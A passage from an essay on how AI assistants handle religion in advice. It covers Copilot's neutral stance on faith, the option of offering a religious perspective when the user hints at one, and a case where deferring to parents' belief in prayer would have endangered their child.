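A defender of the outside view can reply that describing a belief doesn't deny it. Microsoft's Copilot relied on this distinction when the writer Alan Jacobs asked why chatbots never profess a faith, as he records in *hail Satan, but don’t hail Jesus*. It offered to explain what Christians mean by calling Jesus Lord but would not call him that itself. This defence works well for doctrine, where an even-handed assistant also declines to say there is no God. It works less well for advice, because an adviser has to recommend something,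 and many religions reject "do what feels right to you".

Believers can get much better advice by adding one line about their religion, but secular users get suitable advice without explaining themselves, and someone in distress may not think to add the line. Putting religion into every answer would shift the burden to people who don't want religious advice, and could feel like proselytising, as Axios notes. Wingate and colleagues suggest asking whether the user would like a religious perspective, or mentioning it as one possibility. That seems right when the user has given a hint, as the new employee did by mentioning Friday prayer. Inkling had good reason to ask how much the obligation mattered to him.

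An assistant also shouldn't always follow the user's faith, because doing so may harm other people. Kara Neumann's parents sincerely believed that prayer would heal her diabetes. An assistant that advised them by their own standard would have told them to keep praying. The right advice was to call an ambulance, and an assistant could have given it without saying anything about whether God answers prayer.
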